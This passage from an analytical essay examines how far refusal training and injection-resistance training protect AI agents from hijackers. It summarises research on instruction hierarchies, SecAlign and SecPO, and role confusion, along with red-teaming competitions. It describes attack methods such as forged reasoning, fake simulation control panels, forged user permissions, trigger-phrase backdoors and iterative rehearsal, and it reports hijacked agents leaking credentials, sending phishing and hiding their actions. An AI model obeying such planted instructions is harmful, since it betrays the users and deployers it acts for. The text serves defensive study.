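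Using one compliance figure for both kinds of attacker is also a simplification. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model refused 89% of malicious requests from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a separate test of instructions planted in material an agent reads, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. The tests are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that a model can comply with its user at a very different rate than with text planted by a stranger.

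### Hijackers who have some choice

A thief who doesn't care which company's key she steals can look for the company with the best combination of a valuable key and an easily hijacked agent, much as a malware writer looks for the best model. Agents differ enough to make this search worthwhile. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Anthropic's tests of planted instructions on newer models, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic was comparing its own product with its competitors', but the thief would still have reason to choose her target by model unless an independent test found very different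 numbers.

An attacker could also look for the easiest target among companies that all use the same model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts to hijack it in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

If one company hardens its agent, a thief like this may rob another company instead. The first company still gains a lot, but the public gains much less. The thief is still a hijacker, because she has to subvert whichever agent holds the key she chooses, and that agent's refusals lower her chances. But it is only partly true that she can't go elsewhere.

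Other hijackers don't pick a victim. As Anthropic points out, a single piece of text on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it. The attacker who plants it gains from every agent that obeys, while an attacker who picks one victim gains only from the most rewarding one. Suppose ten agents read the page and each has a 5% chance of obeying. The attacker hijacks 0.5 agents on average. If one deployer halves its agent's chance of obeying, his average drops to 0.475, and he can't make up the difference from the other nine because he was already attacking them. Refusals therefore prevent more harm when an attacker targets many agents at once than when he can move on to another company's agent.

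Other attackers can replace the model. Some companies send their requests through a router, a program that decides which model answers each one. A criminal who took over the code reviewer's router could redirect its requests to a model with the refusals removed. He could also write the answers himself, and the wrapper would still run the tools, because it acts on any text in the right format. He wants the company's delegated authority, but he doesn't have to subvert the model the company chose to get it. He is therefore an ordinary intruder rather than a hijacker, and refusals do nothing to stop him.

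A developer may also switch models for its own reasons. Some of Anthropic's safety classifiers for Opus 5 hand suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding tests without added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts to hijack Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8 (both with extended thinking). If a hijacker's planted text could trigger the switch, the hijacker might face an easier target with the same access. This would still be hijacking, but its success would depend on the older model's resistance. Anthropic judges the combination safer overall than Opus 5 alone because Opus 4.8 is less capable, but that is not very reassuring when the attacker mainly wants access.

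A poisoner tampers with the training data or the weights before the company installs the model. He might train it to obey anyone who uses a certain phrase and otherwise behave normally. He is still a hijacker, because he needs to tamper with the particular model that will hold the key. But he doesn't have to get past its refusals, because he can make the model not refuse him. Later refusal training might or might not remove the hidden behaviour, and a test of the model's refusals wouldn't reveal it unless someone happened to use the phrase. If he changes the weights after that training, he can undo any of it. The company's best protection is to be careful about where it gets its data and weights.

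An insider can be either kind of attacker. An engineer who is allowed to choose the model that reviews the company's code could install a compliant one, so refusals wouldn't stop her, and she could probably read the key herself. Suppose instead that a bank clerk can only type questions into an assistant with access to accounts he can't see. He is a hijacker because he can't replace the assistant, and its refusals matter as much against him as against an outsider. He may be more dangerous than the outsider, since he knows how his colleagues use the assistant and can talk to it every day without looking suspicious.

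### Attackers who want the skill as well

The argument also assumes that the hijacker needs the model's authority, but many hijackers would like to use its skill too. An attacker who wants to phish everyone the user is due to meet, as in CAISI's test, needs access to the calendar and mailbox and some ability to write a convincing email.

The attacker doesn't have to get access and ability from the same model. He could have the agent forward the calendar to him, write the emails with an open-weight model on his own computer, and then have the agent send them. Jones and colleagues similarly split a harmful job between models, except that here the irreplaceable model provides access instead of ability. If the agent refuses to write phishing emails, he can easily get them from another model. To stop him, the agent would have to refuse to forward a calendar or to send an email somebody else wrote,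 and office assistants do both all day. Splitting the job does lower his chance of success, because the agent has to obey him twice. If it obeys 5% of the time at each step and the steps are independent, he gets through both only 0.25% of the time.

Some attackers want only a model's skill but can't find that skill in any other model. While only selected defenders had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a criminal who wanted its help with exploits had to go through one of them. He didn't want the defender's files, but no other model would have served him as well, so he was temporarily in the same position as a hijacker. Once GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up at writing Chrome exploits, he could have chosen between models again for that kind of work.

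So the argument applies to any attacker who has no good substitute for the model, even if he doesn't want its authority. Authority is the most durable reason he might lack one, because open-weight models may catch up with a frontier model's skill in a few months but will never come with the company's key.

Refusals may not help much against an attacker who hijacks a defender's model. The defender wants a model that will write exploits, so the model has to agree to much of what the attacker wants. OpenAI combines refusals with classifiers and later detection to limit cyber abuse of its models. An attacker who works through a legitimate customer's agent might get past some of these measures too, because his requests come from the account of a customer who has good reasons to make them.

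### Refusals in a deployer's open-weight copy

Refusal training can be useful even on open-weight models. Anyone can remove it from a copy they run themselves, but it stays in place when they attack a copy that belongs to someone else.

Suppose the malware writer and the software company both download GLM-5.3. He alters his copy until it refuses almost nothing, but this doesn't affect the copy on the company's computers. To alter that copy, the credential thief would have to break into those computers, and if she could do that, she might well be able to take the key without the model's help. So the same training can be nearly useless against the malware writer and still give some protection against the thief. Z.ai's two weeks of extra work on GLM-5.3's safeguards may have helped the companies that deploy it more than tests against determined misusers suggest.

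The refusals in the company's copy are intact, but they may still be weak. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques. One was to write the opening of the model's reasoning, which the thief probably can't do because it requires control over how the software calls the model. Another was a role-playing story, which she could put in a code comment. Open-weight models also did poorly when Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the attacks were largely ones that had worked on the weaker models, including Qwen itself. Even so, a company that deploys an open-weight model probably gets less resistance to attacks than the best hosted models would provide.

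Deployers can also remove the refusals. A security firm whose model declines ordinary work might replace it with one of the altered versions that circulate online. Its agent would then lose whatever protection the refusals gave against hijackers, and the firm might not realise this.

### Practising on the same model

The thief can't switch models, but she can get her own access to the one the company uses, by opening an account if it is hosted or downloading it if it is open-weight. She can then build a mock code reviewer and try attacks on it until one works, so the company sees only the finished attack.

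In January 2025, CAISI showed how much this kind of preparation can help. Staff from CAISI and AISI developed attacks against an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some tasks in a simulated office, then tried the attacks on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank, so an attacker may not need to know much about the deployment she is targeting. That model is now very old, and its results are weak evidence about current ones, but attackers can still practise before they attack.

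An attack that worked in rehearsal may fail on a live attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, the attacks worked again at least half the time. A thief who has rehearsed a successful attack could therefore have a chance of success much closer to 50% than to Opus 4.5's overall rate of 0.5%. This estimate is generous, because the competitors could see the agent's whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas the thief has to guess the company's standing instructions.

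If she doesn't know which model the company uses, she should practise on the one that is hardest to attack among those she can get. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasises that attacks carried over from robust models to weaker ones but not the other way around.

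This limits what she can learn in private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones while avoiding the provider's monitoring. But if Qwen is typical, she won't learn much about a closed model that is hard to fool by practising on an open one that is easy to fool. She may have to practise on the closed model itself, where its developer could notice. Her preparation can also go out of date when the company upgrades its model. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker that had trained on earlier models did far worse against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8.

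### Trying again and again

The thief can also submit more than one code change. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives this for language models that get repeated attempts at a task. At p = 0.5%, 100 tries give the thief about a 39% chance of getting the key.

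Halving p to 0.25% brings that down to 22%, a little more than half of what it was. Over 1,000 tries, her chance only drops from 99% to 92%. The earlier claim that a hijacker loses half her success applies to a single try. Over a long campaign, it is more accurate to say that halving p roughly doubles the number of tries she needs. For an even chance of success, she needs 139 tries at 0.5% and 277 at 0.25%.

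Real tries are not independent in this way. In the same January 2025 work, CAISI found that attempting each of five hijacking tasks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some tasks must have been much harder than others, and repeating the attack on a very hard one doesn't raise the chance of success much.

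Schaeffer and colleagues explain why averages behave like this. When they repeatedly attempted jailbreaks with 159 harmful prompts, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially for each prompt, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across prompts rose much more slowly on most of the models, because a few prompts were so unlikely to succeed that they kept failing for thousands of attempts. For example, suppose half of all companies have an agent that obeys 1% of the time and the other half have one that never obeys. The average success rate is still 0.5% for one attempt, but after 100 attempts it is 32% instead of 39%, and it can never exceed 50%. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives both the slow pattern and the exponential one from a single theoretical model.

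Newer hijacking tests show the same unevenness. Anthropic's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking, and 0.56% succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally hard, the attacker would have broken about 27 of them at least once, but it broke only 13. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. A thief who needs one particular company's key might therefore keep failing however often she tries, while one who can choose her victim can move on to an agent that is easier to hijack.

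So far this assumes that she doesn't learn from her failures. If she can see how the agent reacted and revise the attack, she may do far better than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each. Against GPT-5.5, the original attacks worked on 0.49% of tasks and revision raised this to 65.23%, compared with the 27% expected from independent tries. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the rate started higher, at 2.05%, but rose only to 30.66%, well below the 73% that the formula predicts. The single-try rates therefore didn't predict which model would be harder to hijack over repeated attempts. In *IterInject* (2026), revision also added most of the successes, 616 of 635 hijacks across four models.

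The thief needs feedback to revise her attack, but she sees only the comments that the code reviewer posts. Her failed attempts also stay in the company's records, where somebody may find the hidden instructions. Anthropic says its tests are harsher than reality because real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment and every extra attempt adds to the risk of detection.

Refusals matter more when a failed try can get the thief caught. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of getting her locked out for good. If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.5%, her chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + 0.05(1 − p)), or about 9%, however many tries she is willing to make. Halving p cuts this to just under 5%, so better refusals again take away almost half her success, because she can fail only so many times before she is likely to be locked out. The company can count only the failures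 that happen on its own agent. If she practises on a hosted model, its developer can see her failures there if it is looking, but nobody can see them if she practises on downloaded weights.

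## Refusing harmful requests and refusing unauthorised instructions

The code reviewer could refuse to publish its key because doing so is harmful whoever asks, or because the credential thief has no right to ask. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, but a model needs training in injection resistance to check where an instruction came from. So premise 4 of the argument, that refusal training lowers the thief's chances, depends on how many of a hijacker's requests look harmful in themselves.

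The two tests often give different answers:

| | From someone entitled to instruct the model | From someone with no right to |
|---|---|---|
| Looks harmful | The malware writer asks his own chatbot for malware | A shared document tells an office agent to delete the user's files and demand a ransom |
| Looks harmless | A manager asks her assistant to forward the sales figures to an outside accountant | A stranger's email tells the same assistant to forward the sales figures to him |

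Refusal training covers the top row. Only the harm test can stop the malware writer, because he is the chatbot's user and passes any test of where the request came from. The stranger's email passes the harm test, because forwarding a file is harmful only when the wrong person asks for it, and an assistant that never forwarded files would be useless.

A model can only recognise that sending a company's figures to a stranger is harmful by working out who gave the instruction. Sending the same file to the same address would be fine if the manager had asked for it, so good judgement about what is harmful is not enough by itself.

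Much of what hijackers want is in the bottom right of the table, including the login code in CAISI's test, the bank customer's fee waiver and the job candidate's recommendation.

### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to take account of where its instructions come from. In their example, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, which tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to the sender, and it does. They blamed this on models often giving a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's, and compared it to a computer running every program with full system privileges. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits them with the first training-based response to the problem.

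One proposed remedy ranks the developer's standing instructions (the system message) above the user's messages, and the user's messages above anything a tool returns. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot that the developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to. If the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore that instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

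To teach the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones, the researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For web browsing, they trained an attacker model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when it misled the target, and then trained the target to give its original answer. They treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore, which was simple but prevented the model from following useful ones.

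"The Instruction Hierarchy" tested training a model to put its developer's instructions above conflicting ones from users or outside text. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. Its resistance to attacks improved on all the main tests, by as much as 63% on one. Jailbreaks were deliberately left out of the training data, but resistance to them still rose by more than 30%. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks.

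OpenAI has since added a rank for application developers between the system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule precisely. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that the instructions at rank i allow, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

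Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If a user asks for an answer in Spanish, the acceptable responses are Spanish answers that don't contain the PIN. If a web page then asks for the PIN, no response can satisfy all three instructions, so the model should ignore the web page's request. This rule for handling conflicting instructions doesn't mention harm.

Most of the training tasks are equally harmless. The higher-ranked message might require the word "kiwi" or forbid emoji, and a short program checks whether the model complied. An attacker model keeps rewriting the lower-ranked message until it finds one that the model being trained is likely to obey at that stage. Reinforcement learning then rewards the trained model for resisting. Some tasks count a refusal as a failure, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing whenever it saw a password.

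Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and paid 127 people to attack it. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after. On an internal test of planted instructions, the model's resistance rose from 44% to 100%. But that test used a fixed set of attacks, and on a public test, resistance rose only from 88% to 91%. When the researchers trained an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

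Training of this kind can also strengthen refusals. When the researchers put a safety policy in the system message, 0.7% of the trained model's answers were unsafe, compared with 6.6% of the original's. They suggest that a harmful request from a user then conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, which the model has learned to put first. There is less reason to expect that training a model to refuse harmful requests will help it ignore unauthorised instructions, because learning to refuse malware requests doesn't teach it to ignore a stranger's polite request to forward a file.

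### Marking data apart from instructions

A simpler approach gives outside material no authority. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) added a separate message type for untrusted data and trained models not to follow instructions in it. The method uses preference training and builds on the earlier SecAlign.

To make a training example, the researchers take an ordinary task and its data, such as writing a recipe for the dish the user names and the word "omelette". They insert an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga. The better answer is the recipe the original model writes without the yoga question, and the worse answer is its response to that question. Training then makes the model more likely to write the recipe and less likely to write about yoga when the data contains the question. The inserted instructions never ask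 for anything a model might refuse as harmful, so the model can only learn to ignore them because of where they appear.

A model trained to ignore planted instructions may also learn to ignore legitimate ones. The original SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, which taught models to ignore whatever instruction came last. In many agent tasks that was the user's own request, and one model gave an empty response when asked to adjust a rent payment. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, this raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%.

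*SecAlign* (2024) acknowledges that its method can't defend against jailbreaks, and the newer version leaves malicious users out of its scope. So does *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that the user is benign, that outside material may be hostile, and that the software labels each for the model. A model could therefore get a perfect score on *SecPO*'s tests of planted instructions and still write malware for its own user. Developers can train the same model to refuse both harmful requests and planted instructions, but good results on one don't establish good results on the other.

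SecPO was a response to attackers who adapt. Meta-SecAlign had done well against fixed attacks, but the latest adaptive ones got past it more than 95% of the time. Chen, Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to the formula it trained with. Call the input with a planted instruction x, the good answer g and the bad one b. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the original. Training tries to increase

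m = [log π(g|x) − log π₀(g|x)] − [log π(b|x) − log π₀(b|x)]

by minimising −log σ(βm), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The formula measures how far the model has moved from the original on the same poisoned input, and the pressure to change falls as that distance grows. But the original obeyed many of the planted instructions, so a model can move a long way from it and still be easy to hijack.

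SecPO instead compares the model with the original's behaviour on the clean input, before anyone has planted anything in it. In an invented example, the original favours the bad answer by 5 units of log-probability on the poisoned input and the good answer by 20 on the clean input. A partly trained model favours the good answer by 5 on the poisoned input. For this model, m is 10 under the old formula and −15 under SecPO. With β at 0.1, the value the researchers used, training pushes the model about three times as hard under SecPO.

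They also trained on much stronger attacks. An attacker with 800 tries at each task succeeded on 93.7% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign's version of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. Training on the stronger attacks reduced this to 60.9%, and the new formula reduced it further to 13.3%.

### Why provenance is hard for a model

These methods rely on the wrapper to label each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because developers train models to give text more influence when it carries a privileged label. If the wrapper labelled a web page as user text, this training would make the model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions in the page.

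Even correct labels may not be enough for a model to refuse unauthorised instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. They gave the same passages of ordinary web text different labels, such as user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn how the labels affected that activity.

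Next, the researchers labelled messages from real users as tool output. On four open-weight models, the classifier still rated the text as 76–88% user and at most 20% tool, which suggests that the labels did not govern how the models represented it. A model can therefore represent a command hidden in a web page as a command from its user because it is written like one.

This confusion also predicted successful attacks. The researchers hid a fixed command to leak a file in web pages and varied only the text around it, for instance by stating that what followed came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent leaked the file 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text and 70% of the time when the rating was highest.

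They also forged text in the style of a model's private reasoning. This got six models to comply with harmful requests about 60% of the time, even when the forged argument was absurd. Rewriting the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style cut their success rate from 61% to 10%. So confusion about where text came from can defeat refusal training too.

Ye and colleagues suggest that an agent might resist a web page that asks for a file of passwords either by perceiving the page as outside material or by recognising requests for passwords as a common attack. They think current defences rely mostly on recognising common attacks. This might protect the company's key, since attackers often ask for keys, but it wouldn't help much if the thief wanted something less familiar. A model that treats every request for passwords as suspicious may also refuse its own user.

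The classifier results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at recognising the source of an instruction. Models trained with SecPO resisted kinds of attack they hadn't been trained on, which suggests that training can teach a model to do more than memorise particular attacks. Running the same classifiers on a SecPO model would help to show whether it has learned to recognise the source.

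### Comparing an action with what the user delegated

Ignoring all instructions in outside material is sometimes wrong. A user may tell an agent to set up a program by following its README file, which contains a stranger's instructions. Chen, Peng and colleagues say that getting a model to follow such instructions only when they are consistent with the trusted request remains an open problem. They warn that an instruction can be relevant to the task without being authorised.

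Their remaining failures illustrate the difference. In one, the user asked the agent to repair a Python installation, and according to a README, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran an extra piece of code. The agent did both. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks the researchers examined from one test set, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

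Intent-checking compares each proposed action with what the user delegated. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, base their version on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of its setting. An agent would consider who is asking, who would receive the result, whose information is involved, what kind of information or action it is, and on what authority the agent would act. In the sales figures example, a stranger asks the assistant to send him the company's file and the manager never authorised sending it, so forwarding it is wrong even though the assistant forwards files every day.

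To test whether models make this comparison, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had approval to reply, and the neutral version said only that an automated reply would be fine. The user had either asked only for a summary or authorised replies. The system message allowed the assistant to send email when appropriate. The table gives the share of cases in which the assistant replied.

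| Model | Summary only, email claims approval | Summary only, neutral email | Replies authorised, email claims approval | Replies authorised, neutral email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.0% | 49.8% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| The same model with Meta-SecAlign training | 88.2% | 85.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Ideally, the assistant would never reply when the user only wanted a summary. The model trained to resist injections replied far more often than the original. Both models often replied without the user's authority even when nobody had lied to them, and the false claim of approval raised the rate by only about three or four percentage points, so deception wasn't the main problem.

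It isn't clear why the training made this worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that it may have taught the model to resist only text that looks like an injection, or assumed a setting in which no outside action is ever appropriate. The training might also have made the model more likely to use its tools, since the trained Llama completed 84.5% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks and the original completed 59.8%. Sending a polite acknowledgement is a fairly minor failure, and these rates might not carry over to riskier actions.

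In a separate test, the researchers gave both models emails containing about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest, and asked them to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent any email, but the original flagged 89.8% of the injections and the trained model only 54.6%. A model that ignores the thief's instructions without reporting them protects the key but gives the company less chance of catching her.

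Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, did much better on the paired emails, sending an unauthorised reply less than 1% of the time in a sample of 150 cases. Another copy of Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the attacks, with feedback after each failure. It had three independent runs at each case, with up to 15 emails per run, and succeeded in 96.7% of cases. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user that appeared to give permission. In one case the assistant had recognised the plain version as an injection, but described the forged permission as something the user had "explicitly stated". Intent-checking can't work if an attacker can change what the agent believes the user delegated.

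Clearer delegation makes agents less likely to follow unauthorised instructions. In another experiment, a user gave an agent authority over one kind of task, and a colleague then asked for something outside it. When the agent had no earlier dealings with the colleague, three recent models complied 30–36% of the time. After the agent had handled some legitimate requests from the same colleague, Sonnet 4.6 complied 7.0% of the time and the other two about 24%.

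Another test put an authorised internal task and an unauthorised email to an outsider in the same thread. GPT-5.2 sent the email in 65% of cases. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12%, and two other models stopped sending the email altogether.

### Can any policy get this right?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the department head did approve it, the agent should go ahead. But an attacker could send the same email without any approval, and an agent that can't check the claim can't tell the difference.

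They also prove a narrower result about two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the action is appropriate and one in which it is an attack. Whatever policy the agent follows, it must act with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

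The proof is sound, but the researchers acknowledge that it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. There may be no such pair in the credential thief's case, because the software company presumably never wants its code reviewer to follow an instruction in a proposed change to publish the key. A flat ban on following such instructions would stop her without blocking anything legitimate. The argument is stronger for agents whose job is to act on what outsiders tell them, such as those that handle refunds or bookings.

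The two errors also differ in cost. Suppose 1% of refund requests are forged, approving a forged one costs the company £1,000, and blocking a genuine one costs £5. Approving every request would cost an average of £10 per request and blocking every request would cost £4.95, so blocking is better. If only one request in 1,000 were forged, approving would cost £1 and blocking about £5, so approving would be better. The company could therefore choose the policy whose mistakes cost less on average, though the agent would still make some.

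The agent may also be able to check for approval by looking in the finance system, verifying a digital signature, or asking the department head. Any of these checks could distinguish the two situations, and the theorem would then no longer apply to them. A similar check could probably catch the forged permissions that fooled Sonnet 4.6, because the deployer's software could compare a message supposedly from the user with the mail the user actually sent.

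Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that verification can resolve particular cases, but they reply that an attacker can invent any number of stories and each check covers only some of them. An attacker who had taken over the department head's account would pass several checks. Asking the user about everything would work better, but the user would then be doing much of the agent's job. So the argument is convincing for a fully autonomous agent that must act on claims it can't check, but much weaker for an agent with a narrow job and reliable records to consult.

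### Which hijacks refusal training can stop

Ordinary refusal training can stop a hijack when the requested act looks wrong no matter who asks for it. An agent might refuse to write a ransom demand or send phishing emails even if it had mistaken the attacker for its user. This is useful because models easily confuse the two. But the attacker can often have another model do the part that looks harmful.

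Stopping the bank's customer takes both kinds of training. Refusal training may stop the model from disclosing other people's account details, but to deny her the fee waiver, the model must be trained to put the bank's rule above her wishes. Marking outside material as untrusted wouldn't help with either request, because her messages arrive in the user's own channel.

A hijacker may also meet refusals from other models while she prepares her attack, but she can choose which model to use for this work, so she can switch to a willing one. Chen, Peng and colleagues noticed that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help build injection attacks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were willing.

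The code reviewer's key is a borderline case. A model may refuse to publish it, even if it doesn't know who asked, because requests for keys are familiar attacks. If the thief instead wanted the model to approve a faulty code change or forward a harmless-looking file, refusal training would give the model little reason to decline. Premise 4 is therefore true of openly harmful hijacks, but it is true of many others only if "refusal training" includes training to resist injections.

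## What tests of hijacked agents show

If refusal training protects against hijackers, models that are better at refusing harmful requests should also be harder to hijack. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that measured both qualities, comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

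DeepSeek's models were much more vulnerable than US frontier models to both hijacking and jailbreaking, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login credentials. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

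R1-0528 was therefore about 12 times worse on the jailbreak test too. This could be because the same training protects against both threats, or because companies that work hard on refusals also work hard on injection resistance. OpenAI, for example, had published its method for ranking instructions by source the year before. The results can't separate these explanations, because the seven models come from only three companies, whose training differs in many other ways, and nobody varied the refusal training while keeping the rest the same.

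A more general weakness could also cause both failures. A jailbreak test measures whether clever wording can get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and a model that is easily swayed by insistent text may be swayed whether the text comes from its user or from a web page. Training such a model to resist that text could help against both kinds of attacker, even if more training to refuse malware requests would not.

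### A public hijacking competition

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, that tested only hijacking, but with human attackers and more models. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. In each scenario, a user gave an agent an innocent job. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker has to get the assistant to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

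Marking an email as read isn't harmful in itself, so refusal training would do little to stop the assistant from doing it. Other scenarios involved actions that look more harmful, such as adding a backdoor to a program while fixing a bug. The organisers chose actions related to the agent's existing task and left for later work the question of how much this helps the attacker. They broke down success rates by model and by type of agent. Also breaking them down by how harmful the request looked would have tested refusal training better.

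In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also hid what it had done. This lowers the published success rates, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the other conditions. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts. The rate of harmful actions is more relevant to the credential thief, because she can copy the key as soon as it appears in a public comment, even if the code reviewer later reveals what it did.

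In another way, the competition was too easy for the attackers, who could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attacks over several turns.

More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. The researchers compared how often attacks succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Attacks tended to succeed less often against higher-scoring models, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and, with so few models, could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, also found no uniform link with capability.

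All the Claude and GPT models had low hijacking rates, and the researchers think a company's training recipe affects resistance more than its models' raw ability does. They can't say which part of the recipe is responsible. Meta's SecAlign-70B did worse than the Claude and GPT families even though it was trained specifically to resist prompt injections.

Attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded 1–5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and more than 10% of the time on every other model. One attack template told the agent that it was inside a simulation and supplied a fake control panel. With only small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

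Dziemian and colleagues suspect that attacks like this exploit a weakness that many models share in how they follow instructions. This seems plausible, because a fake control panel makes a harmful request appear to come from someone with authority over the agent, without making it look harmless. Forging the agent's own reasoning, the most successful strategy overall, also misleads the model about who is speaking, as Ye and colleagues found in their experiments. A model could become much better at recognising harmful requests and still fall for either trick when the request looks ordinary.

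### How often agents refuse

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) counted how often agents under attack explicitly refused. The researchers gave 19 models 40 long computing jobs, such as debugging a program or setting up a server. Each agent ran one command at a time in an isolated environment. The researchers hid instructions where the agent would probably look, including in file names, configuration files and command output. The 56 attacks included stealing credentials, creating administrator accounts and corrupting files.

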